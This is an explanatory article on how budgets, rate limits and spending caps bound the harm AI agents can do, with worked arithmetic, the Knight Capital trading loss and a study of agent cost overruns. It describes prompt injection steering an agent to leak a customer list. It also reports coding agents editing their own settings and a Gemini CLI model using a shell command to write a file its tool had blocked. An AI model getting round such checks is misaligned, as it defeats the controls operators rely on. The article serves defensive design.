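# Budgets, rate limits and spending caps as bounds on the harm an AI agent can do

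## What a numerical limit on an agent can bound

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a command, query a database, send an email or pay an invoice. The software executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next request. This loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. It costs money throughout, because companies that host models charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and many of the services an agent calls charge too.

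An agent's operator, the person or firm that deploys it and pays the bill, often sets a numerical limit on it, such as a token budget, a maximum number of requests per minute, a monthly ceiling on a cloud account, or a limit on a payment card. Such a limit is easy to set and can work even when nobody understands why the agent misbehaved. But it limits only what it measures. An agent with a spending limit can still do a good deal of damage while spending almost nothing.

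A hypothetical small shop that sells bicycle parts online gives an agent access to its support mailbox, order database and company card, and asks it to answer customers and keep parts in stock. The agent holds credentials, which are the passwords and keys that other systems accept as proof that a request comes from the shop. Its blast radius is the most harm it could do with that access, by error or under someone else's influence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) includes in the radius whatever the agent can reach through its credentials, file permissions and network routes, and through any service that will act on its behalf. If the shop's agent cannot delete the backups itself but can have a helper program delete them, the backups are inside the radius.

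Outsiders usually influence an agent through prompt injection. They put text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes it follow them instead of its user. This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. The shop's agent reads email from strangers all day, so its operator cannot set a limit based on the agent's usual behaviour, because an attacker will look for the most harmful action the limit allows.

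### Caps, rates and alerts

A cumulative cap limits the total an agent may spend or do over a task, a period or a lifetime, for example to $100 a day on the shop's card. A per-action cap limits the size of any single payment or call, for example to $40 per purchase. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in a given time, for example to 60 requests a minute.

Each limit leaves a gap on its own. With only the $40 cap per purchase, an agent can spend $20,000 over 500 purchases. With only the daily cap, it can spend the whole $100 on one bad purchase. With only the rate limit, an agent that buys $5 credit reports can spend $300 a minute. Providers therefore tend to combine limits. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for paid access to its Claude models, the company applies both spend limits, which cap monthly cost, and rate limits, which cap the number of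 requests over a period.

What happens at a threshold matters as much as where it is set. A hard limit makes the next action fail once the total reaches the threshold. An alert only reports that the total has crossed it. "Budget" can mean either, so an operator in a hurry can mistake an alert for a hard limit. In Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the operator has to choose between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". Nebius, another cloud provider, warns that its budgets do not stop or cap usage, and directs customers who want a limit to request a lower quota.

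An alert still has some value, but a person has to act on it to stop the spending. If the shop's agent starts wasting $2 a minute and the owner sleeps for eight hours before reading the alert, the shop loses another $960.

### Where the check has to sit

A limit binds an agent only if a mechanism outside the agent enforces it before the agent acts, and the agent cannot change that mechanism. James Anderson described such a mechanism, the reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The US government's catalogue of security controls still uses the idea. Under its text, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reference monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

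An instruction to the model meets none of these requirements. If the shop writes "never spend more than $100 a day" into the agent's standing instructions, the model may lose count or disregard the rule. A hostile email arrives in the same input as the rule and may override it. Nobody can establish beforehand what the model will do in every case. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about all rules that exist only in the prompt, the text that a model receives, and argues that the check has to run outside the model.

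Enforcing a limit outside the model is not enough if the agent can get around it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, whose file-writing tool blocks writes outside its assigned folder. In all five runs with a real model, the model used a shell command to write the forbidden file. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. Similarly, a tight limit on the shop's card would not cap spending if the agent could also use an open credit account with a supplier.

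In the same experiments, all three agents could write to their own settings files when run in their most permissive mode. The researchers did not show that the programs then adopted the changes, but a spending limit plainly does not belong in a file that the agent can edit. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules, appropriately lets the agent submit calls for execution but not alter the policy or issue approvals.

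Timing is the remaining requirement, and it is the one that real limits most often meet only in part.

### How far spending can pass the cap

Suppose the shop has a hard limit of $100 a day and the agent cannot bypass it. Spending can still pass $100, because the check compares the limit with a recorded total that may be out of date. The metering delay is the time between an action and its appearance in that total. The overshoot is the amount by which actual spending exceeds the limit.

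At the moment when the recorded total reaches the cap, the record describes the account as it stood one delay earlier. Whatever the agent has spent since then comes on top. So, for a steady stream of small charges:

worst spending in a period = cap + (maximum spending rate × metering delay)

For an agent that can spend at most $2 a minute under a $100 cap, the delay decides nearly everything:

| Metering delay | Overshoot | Worst spending |
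|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.17 | $100.17 |
| 10 minutes | $20 | $120 |
| 4 hours | $480 | $580 |

The overshoot is the agent's spending rate times the metering delay, so it doesn't depend on the cap. If a four-hour delay produces an overshoot of $480, cutting the cap from $100 to $20 lowers the worst case only from $580 to $500. An operator who wants to lose no more than $100 would have to set the cap at $100 minus the overshoot, which is impossible when the overshoot alone is $480. The operator then needs a faster meter or an agent that spends more slowly. Google Cloud advises customers to set the budget slightly below their absolute limit and charges them for any overage. A slightly lower budget is enough only when the overshoot is small, and in some cloud accounts the delay has been about a day.

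The formula also needs a maximum spending rate, which a rate limit can provide but a dollar cap cannot. If the shop's agent is limited to 10 requests a minute and no request costs more than $0.20, it can spend at most $2 a minute.

Overshoot can occur with an instantaneous meter too, when several actions run at once. Many systems check the total before a call and record the cost after it, so calls in progress do not count. Say the record stands at $99 and twenty copies of the agent each ask to make a call that may cost up to $3. Since $99 is below $100, all twenty pass, and the total can reach $159. In general:

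worst spending in a period = cap + (number of concurrent actions × largest single action)

With one agent making one call at a time, the overshoot is at most the cost of one call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes both patterns and a way to close the gap by reserving money before each call. The software works out the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the remaining budget in one indivisible step. If the budget can't cover that amount, the software doesn't send the call. If the call costs less than the amount reserved, the software returns the difference to the budget. With $1 left, all twenty of the $3 requests would fail and the overshoot would be zero.

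This works only if the reserved amount is a true maximum. The provider has to keep its prices steady and respect the limit on the length of the model's answer, and it has to report usage truthfully so that the software returns the right difference. Reservations also tie up money. Twenty workers that each reserve $3 tie up $60, even if their calls turn out to cost a few cents. *Agenra* takes a cautious approach to failed calls and counts every attempt it admits against the quota, even when nobody knows whether the action took effect.

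A hard limit blocks new actions but doesn't cancel earlier commitments. When a Google Cloud cap trips, requests already in progress still finish, and storage and rented machines continue to incur charges. If the shop's agent rents a $30-a-day server and the cap trips at the end of the second day, the server adds another $840 over the rest of a 30-day month unless someone switches it off. A merchant can also get a card payment approved for one amount and later collect another. An operator has to add these charges to the totals above.

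A cap of $100 a day resets daily, so it permits $3,000 over an unattended 30-day month, and the overshoot recurs each day too. With the four-hour delay, the month's worst case is 30 × $580, or $17,400. An agent can also spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. After a monthly cap has tripped, both Google Cloud and Anthropic restore service automatically at the start of the next month, so an agent with an unrepaired fault starts spending again. A lifetime cap that only a person can renew prevents the total from growing with each new period.

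### The token bucket

Rate limits have their own arithmetic. Anthropic and the cloud provider AWS both use an algorithm called the token bucket, whose tokens are simply permits and have nothing to do with the fragments of text that models process. It works as follows:

1. The bucket has a fixed capacity, say 10 tokens, and starts full.
2. Each call removes one token and goes ahead.
3. A call that finds the bucket empty fails and removes nothing.
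4. The software adds tokens at a fixed rate, say one a second, and discards any that do not fit.

An agent that calls as fast as it can gets 10 calls through at once, and the eleventh fails. After that, one new token each second allows one more call. After an hour the agent has made 10 + 3,600 = 3,610 successful calls, and after a day 86,410. Over any period, the number of successful calls is at most the capacity plus the refill rate times the length of the period.

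AWS calls the bucket's capacity the burst rate and its refill the sustained rate. Increasing the capacity from 10 to 100 adds 90 calls to the hour, while doubling the refill adds 3,600. The capacity therefore matters more to an operator worried about a sudden flood of calls, and the refill matters more to one worried about an agent left running over a weekend.

A simpler method counts calls within each clock minute and resets the count when the minute ends. Under a limit of 60 a minute, an agent could make 60 calls in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Continuous refilling mostly closes that loophole. Both methods allow new calls indefinitely, so a rate limit gives a person time to notice a problem but doesn't cap the total if nobody does.

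The real allowance can be larger than the advertised one for two reasons. First, the limit may apply separately to each kind of request. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes a system in which using up the allowance for one operation doesn't reduce the allowance for others. Second, the limit may exclude some of what the operator pays for. Anthropic's standard limit on input tokens excludes text cached from an earlier request, although the company still bills for it at a reduced price. In Anthropic's example, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million when four fifths of the text is cached.

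### From counting calls to bounding harm

Once the number of calls has a ceiling, a bound on total harm seems to follow:

total harm ≤ number of calls × greatest harm per call

If the shop's agent can only look up part numbers at two cents each, a limit of 3,610 calls an hour keeps the cost to at most $72.20 an hour. This is a good bound because the price list fixes the harm of each lookup. But if the agent can run any command on the order database, the greatest harm from a single call is the loss of the database, and even a limit of one call a day allows the command that deletes it.

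Multiplying the number of calls by the harm per call gives a bound only if the harm per call is itself bounded, which a limit on the number of calls cannot ensure. A per-action cap bounds the harm for payments. Most other actions need restrictions on access, such as a login that can read orders but not delete them, a person's approval before anything irreversible, and backups that none of the agent's credentials can reach. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly separates budgets from authorization. A budget is one of several conditions that must all hold before an action runs, and it does not authorize the action it measures, so having $60 left does not entitle the shop's agent to drop a database table.

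"Greatest harm per call" also has to mean the most harm a call can add, given the calls before it. Reading one customer's record does little harm, but reading 3,610 of them may amount to copying the whole customer list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and lists rate limits and budget caps alongside restrictions on files and networks. Permissions alone can't prevent the copying, because the agent needs to read customer records to answer questions, but a limit of 50 records a day keeps it from copying the whole list in one afternoon.

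*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) approximates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the exposure within the action's reach. If each step has the same small chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at one in a thousand, that is about 10% over 100 steps, 18% over 200 and 63% over 1,000. The paper says this probability rises faster than in proportion to the number of steps, but by its own formula it rises more slowly. A limit on steps or calls is therefore useful because it reduces the chance of a disaster, but it doesn't reduce the disaster's size. The paper also notes that h is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past experience a poor guide.

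A budget can also be measured in harm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the blast radius, fixed when the system goes into service. An agent can affect a resource only if it has permission and the resource's weight is no more than its remaining budget. The system deducts the weight before the action executes. If the shop gave the order database a weight of 1, a single customer record 0.001 and the agent a budget of 0.05, the agent could read 50 records but could never delete the database. The mathematics is sound, but how well the budget limits harm depends on the accuracy of the weights. To set them, someone has to foresee what each resource is worth to the people who depend on it, which an operator doesn't have to do to set a dollar limit.

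### Whose loss the number measures

A spending limit measures what the operator pays. Harm to anyone else counts toward the limit only if it also costs the operator money, and often it costs very little. Suppose the shop's agent misreads a manufacturer's notice and emails 5,000 customers that a recalled brake is safe to ride. At a tenth of a cent per email, the emails cost $5, so the $100 cap doesn't stop them. By contrast, if the agent gets stuck and buys the same part-number lookup thousands of times, the shop itself loses the money, and the cap limits that loss to $100.

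Prompt injection widens the gap between what an agent spends and the harm it can do. A daily spending cap limits how much money an attacker can steal by hijacking the agent, but an attacker who wants the customer list only needs the agent to send one message with the file attached, which costs almost nothing. To address this case, a developer could, for example, limit how many records the agent reads or how many messages it sends to new recipients, or remove the relevant permission.

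A hard limit can also shift harm from the operator to other people. An attacker who floods the shop's mailbox with long messages can use up the day's token budget by nine in the morning. Li and colleagues class such attacks as denial of service (deliberately exhausting a resource that others need) that also costs the operator money. The cap limits that expense, but it also stops the agent from answering anyone until midnight, including a customer asking whether it is safe to ride home on a cracked fork.

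## Knight Capital and the US rule on trading limits

Stock-trading firms were putting limits on fast, unattended software long before anyone deployed AI agents. Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and contained no language model, but like an AI agent, it acted on a live system with its operator's money.

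The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight's router received customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

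In July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check the work.

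The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, whose count no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 parent orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later at the market price. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

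Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

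### A $2 million limit that nothing enforced

Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million on its 33 Account, where its systems placed positions from trades they could not match to a customer's order. A gross limit adds purchases and short sales together. Measured this way, the unwanted positions in the account came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit.

The SEC found that Knight had not linked the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders after the account passed its $2 million limit. The limit didn't work as an alert either, because Knight's main monitoring tool generated no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure. The tool displayed positions only after trades had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. Senior staff noticed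 a large position building at the open, but couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

Knight also had a control on prices that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The control did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

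### What the Market Access Rule requires

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

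The rule requires a broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. The broker's systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a threshold, before the order reaches an exchange. They must also be reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders, such as apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks, or accepted customers' assurances that they had their own. The rule ended both practices, although a broker may still assign certain controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

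During the consultation, one commenter proposed measuring exposure by completed trades. The SEC insisted on counting orders as the broker enters them, because exposure can build up very quickly. Counting at entry removes the metering delay, but it overstates the exposure of firms that expect only a few of their orders to execute. The SEC therefore allowed brokers to discount open orders by the likelihood that they will execute, which makes the limit depend on the accuracy of that forecast. If a broker counts each order at 5% of its value, a $1 million threshold allows $20 million of orders, all of which may execute in a malfunction.

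The SEC also dealt with customers who trade in several places at once. A broker may split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange by using what is left at another. Some of the allowance may therefore go unused, as can also happen when a system reserves money before each call.

### How an exposure limit would have stopped the orders

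Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares at $20, and the router splits the order into ten child orders worth $2,000 each. After all ten have filled, the faulty code keeps sending more. A separate program between the router and the exchange adds up the value of everything sent beyond what customers ordered, and it enforces a limit of $2 million:

1. The eleventh order is the first surplus one. It raises the total from zero to $2,000 and goes through.
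2. Each further order adds $2,000, and the thousandth surplus order brings the total to exactly $2 million.
3. The next order would bring the total to $2,002,000, so the program rejects it and every one after it.

A per-order limit of $50,000 would have let through all of these $2,000 orders, however many there were. Knight's trades averaged only about 99 shares, so a per-order limit low enough to block them would also have blocked most of the firm's ordinary business.

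Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. Assuming a steady pace, and losses in proportion to the positions, an automatic limit on gross exposure would have had roughly these effects:

| Limit on gross exposure | Time until it trips | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
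| No working limit | 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million |

Even a limit 250 times larger than the one on the 33 Account would have prevented more than 90% of the loss if it had been connected to the router, so Knight did not need to set the limit precisely.

The limit also had to apply to gross exposure, which adds long and short positions together. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only about $350 million at the end, so a $500 million limit on net exposure might never have tripped. Even a gross limit caps the size of the positions, not the loss on them. A firm can't lose more on shares it has bought than it paid for them, but a short position can lose more than its original value if the price more than doubles.

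### Limits that failed to reach the orders

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. In later cases, other firms also had controls that did not apply to the orders that caused the trouble.

SpeedRoute, a firm that routes orders for other brokers, did not apply its credit limits to any of its clients for part of the period under review, partly because of an incorrect system setting. According to an account on ChartExchange, it learned of the problem in late 2018, took more than a year to fix it completely, and kept sending orders to Nasdaq in the meantime. Citadel Securities' price check did not cover orders that a client had cancelled and replaced. FX News Group's *Citadel Securities gets a slap on the wrist for violating Nasdaq rules* describes a replacement order that the firm passed on to an exchange with a limit price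 of $5,393, when the share was trading at about $54.

Another broker had a control that paused any customer order larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* explains that orders routed internally were exempt, and that a coding error had labelled one public trading strategy as internal. In January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares, or 384% of the daily average, bypassed the check. The price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute, and Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. The order was worth about $18,200 at the starting price, so few dollar limits would have caught it. The volume limit would have paused it if it had applied.

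In August 2013 a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 options orders to exchanges, all priced at $1. The firm had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing messages above a certain rate, but the SEC (2015) found that an employee had lifted several of them. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. The rule's requirement that brokers have exclusive control of their limits prevents customers from changing them, but it does not stop a broker's own staff from overriding them under pressure.

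The SEC also found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic cut-off if it passed its threshold. At Knight's average pace, a firm could take on $4.4 billion of positions between calculations.

### Thresholds too high to bind

The rule lets brokers set their own limits, and they have a commercial reason to set them high, because a tight limit sometimes rejects a customer's genuine large order. Merrill Lynch's limits were in operation but were set so high that they blocked hardly any orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about three months of normal trading. The SEC linked Merrill to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014,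 and the firm paid $12.5 million.

In one of them, shares in Anadarko Petroleum fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. A trader feared that an order to sell 400,000 shares might not go through and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. Merrill's controls would have allowed an order for 10 million, according to Fortune (2016). After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that it could have operated with much lower limits earlier.

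Merrill had reviewed its controls periodically. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, the reviewers checked that the controls worked as designed but not whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. A limit set too high can pass that kind of review for years without stopping a bad order.

The problem has continued since the Merrill case. TD Securities and its predecessor Cowen had inadequate controls from at least November 2021 until April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The firm had set its volume control at 500% of a stock's daily average, so one order could match a week of trading. It later cut the figure to 30%. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* adds that Cowen settled charges over the same weakness in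 2023 and told regulators it had fixed the problem or was fixing it, but it had not done so. Nasdaq Texas fined the firm $85,000, which is small compared with what a large broker might earn by accepting every order.

Enforcement cases are a skewed sample, because when a limit blocks an order, there is no disruption for regulators to investigate. The cases can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, but they do show that firms still make the basic mistakes. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among its current findings, along with temporary increases that firms made without proper approval or failed to reverse. It recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger and whether their settings would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios.

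### Orders that stay within the limits

An order that a firm can easily afford can still move the market. In September 2012, a Merrill trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 Tyco shares to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The size was what the customer wanted, so a size limit that allowed the customer's order would also have allowed this mistake. FINRA suggests adding checks on market impact, such as comparing an order with the trading available to absorb it.

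Capital thresholds, like spending caps, also do not count other people's losses. While Knight's router was malfunctioning, 75 stocks moved by more than 5%, and Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading in each. The SEC noted that some other investors got worse prices as a result and some got better ones. Knight's $460 million loss does not include what those investors lost.

Deliberate manipulation is even harder to catch with a threshold, because each order may look normal. In a wash trade, someone trades with themselves to give a false impression of activity, and their holdings don't change. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Manipulation Surveillance Failure* describes a broker that failed to monitor foreign firms' accounts for wash trades and coordinated trading. In one instance, bursts of trading inflated a cheap stock's price by about 500%.

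To help detect manipulation, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to send their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. But the SEC accepted that brokers look for fraud and manipulation after the trade, and it did not require them to do so immediately.

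## Token budgets: 63 overruns and the attempts to stop them

A language-model agent can repeat a paid request much as Knight's router repeated its orders, but the loss builds up more slowly because each request usually costs cents. A numerical limit should work well here, since the loss falls on the operator's own bill and is measured in the same unit as a spending cap. However, many agents have run with no limit, or with one that measured the wrong quantity or was checked too late.

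### Why an agent's bill has no natural ceiling

Model providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Khan lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and a 300-token answer costs 0.8 cents.

An agent makes many requests for one task, and its software usually resends the whole conversation each time, including every file and error message. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The first request contains 1,000 input tokens, the tenth contains 10,000, and n requests contain 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 in total. Ten requests use 55,000 input tokens and cost about 14 cents. A hundred use 5.05 million and cost $12.63, so ten times as many turns cost about 92 times as much. Discounts for cached text lower these figures, but the cost still grows faster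 than the number of turns. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives this as a reason why the same bug fix can cost different amounts. If the agent has already read a dozen other files in the same session, every later request includes them too.

The agent loop does not stop itself at a particular cost. As OpenAI describes it, the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. If a tool keeps returning an error and the model keeps retrying, the loop may never end. Developers can set a maximum number of turns or dollars, but both settings described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* default to no limit. Docker's software for running agents, described in *Budget*, also runs them without a budget unless the developer declares one.

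Agents can also start sub-agents, each of which handles part of the job in its own loop. If every agent starts three more, four rounds of delegation produce 121 agents, all using tokens.

### The overruns Khan collected

Khan, an independent researcher, documented 63 confirmed overruns in 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults. Khan chose projects that at least 1,000 users had starred and that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. These were the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

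A second person labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or requests for new features, without seeing Khan's labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837, which is high. However, the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that the two raters did not score, so their agreement doesn't confirm that exact count.

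The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44. Khan sorted the 110 cases into eight causes. The most common was retry loops, with 27 cases, followed by users being unable to properly see what they were spending, with 22. Many cases fit more than one cause. For instance, if a program ignores the user's limit on retries, the overrun is both a retry loop and a dropped setting. The counts therefore give only a rough idea of which causes are common.

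The largest documented loss was about $2,150, which one user of the Danswer project reported. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because a fault made the agent repeatedly run compaction, the step in which it summarizes a long conversation to fit the model's input. Some overruns did not involve a loop. In the Mastra project, a component that monitored an agent's work sent as many as 2 million tokens in a single call, which would cost $5 at GPT-4o's input price, and a limit on the number of calls would have done little to prevent this.

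Khan's catalog shows that overruns recur across independently written projects, but not how common they are. Khan looked for projects with signs of the problem, and nobody knows how many runs those projects' users completed without trouble. The catalog also leaves out commercial products whose fault reports are private. It has 25 cases from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but far more people were using agents by 2025.

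As a check, Khan selected 20 agent projects by popularity alone and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the original selection created the pattern. However, only one person coded these reports, and for many of them read only the title and first comment. Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid. That is weak evidence against existing limits, because people rarely file a fault report about a limit that worked.

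### Reserving the money before the call

Microsoft argues that a monthly budget cap can't stop a runaway task, because it acts on a total that is known only after the money has gone. Reserving the money before each call avoids this. Suppose an agent has 5 cents left and wants to send GPT-4o a prompt of 8,000 bytes, which is about 2,000 tokens of ordinary English, with the answer limited to 1,000 tokens. Khan's reservation method then works as follows:

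1. The software estimates the most the call can cost. A token normally covers at least one byte of text, so 8,000 bytes should contain at most 8,000 tokens, which cost 2 cents. The longest permitted answer costs another cent, for a maximum of 3 cents.
2. The balance covers that amount, so the software subtracts 3 cents, leaving 2 cents, and sends the call.
3. It settles the account. The provider reports 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, which cost 0.8 cents, so the software returns 2.2 cents and the balance becomes 4.2 cents. If the call fails, the software keeps the whole reservation, because the provider may still charge for it.

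After three identical calls, the agent has 2.6 cents left. The software refuses the fourth because it could cost 3 cents, though it would probably cost only 0.8. The agent stays within its budget but leaves more than half of it unspent.

With Anthropic's models, descriptions of the available tools can push the billed input above the estimate from counting bytes, so Khan doubles that estimate. The worst undercount in the tests was by a factor of 1.88, so doubling leaves a fairly thin margin.

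Khan compared this method with five existing ways to limit an agent, on a task where the agent kept retrying after errors. With a cap of 2 cents, all five overshot in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. Three of the five were step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which count turns or iterations, not money. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call finished.

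Step limits did worst when each step was expensive. In another test, with a cap of 0.54 cents, CrewAI's limit of five iterations let a Claude model spend 7.5 cents, or 14 times the cap. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to providers and tracks their cost, let the same model spend 0.91 cents, which is 168% of the cap but only about a third of a cent over it. Khan's own software stayed under the cap on that model by refusing the first call, so the model did no work.

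### Two sub-agents and one balance

Like the twenty copies of the bicycle shop's agent, sub-agents can overspend a shared balance if they check it at the same time. Suppose two sub-agents share a budget with $10 left, and each is about to make an $8 call. If both see the $10 before either call finishes, both calls go through and the sub-agents spend $16, $6 too much. The recorded balance can also be wrong. If each sub-agent's software subtracts $8 from $10 and saves the result, the balance reads $2, and a third sub-agent may spend it.

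A lock prevents this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check and change the balance. The first reserves $8, and the second finds only $2 left and has to stop. The operator can also split the budget in advance and give each sub-agent $5. This prevents overspending too, but leaves both sub-agents with too little for their $8 calls.

Khan tested these arrangements with three sub-agents making calls at the same time. In the table, one unit is a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, and the software estimated each call's maximum cost at 31.

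| Arrangement | Cap | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the lock, the software allowed only one call. Two would have fitted within the cap, since they cost 46 units together, but their reservations came to 62. Khan also tested a locked balance in another programming language, with a smaller prompt, and it never overshot either. The model's settings made its behaviour nearly identical from run to run, so the error's occurrence in all 30 runs shows that it is real but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Khan also wrote the faulty version for the experiment, modelling it on a pattern found in 11 of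 the catalog's cases.

Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Code that copies a budget, or spends from one after handing it to a sub-agent, won't compile. A correctly locked counter in Python held the cap equally well, so the Rust version's advantage is that it doesn't rely on every developer remembering the lock. With a single agent there is nothing to synchronize, and a four-line counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Someone running one agent can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple counter.

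Neither version coordinates spending across separate copies of a program. If an operator runs the same agent on five servers and each keeps its own $10 budget, the combined cap is $50. Holding the total to $10 requires a shared service that issues reservations to all five. Khan sketches such a service but has not tested it in production. A provider's account-level spending limit covers every copy, but also every other task on the account.

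Commercial agents now share budgets among sub-agents, but they differ in how they stop work in progress. In Anthropic's agent software, spending by sub-agents counts toward the dollar cap. Once the total reaches the cap, the software refuses to start more sub-agents and stops those running in the background. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a sub-agent can finish its current response before it detects that the shared budget has run out. The developer rka-oai (2026) therefore calls the limit "intentionally a soft boundary" in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*. If ten sub-agents each have 5,000 tokens left to write when a 100,000-token budget runs out, they can exceed it by 50,000.

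### What reservations cost, and the tokens they miss

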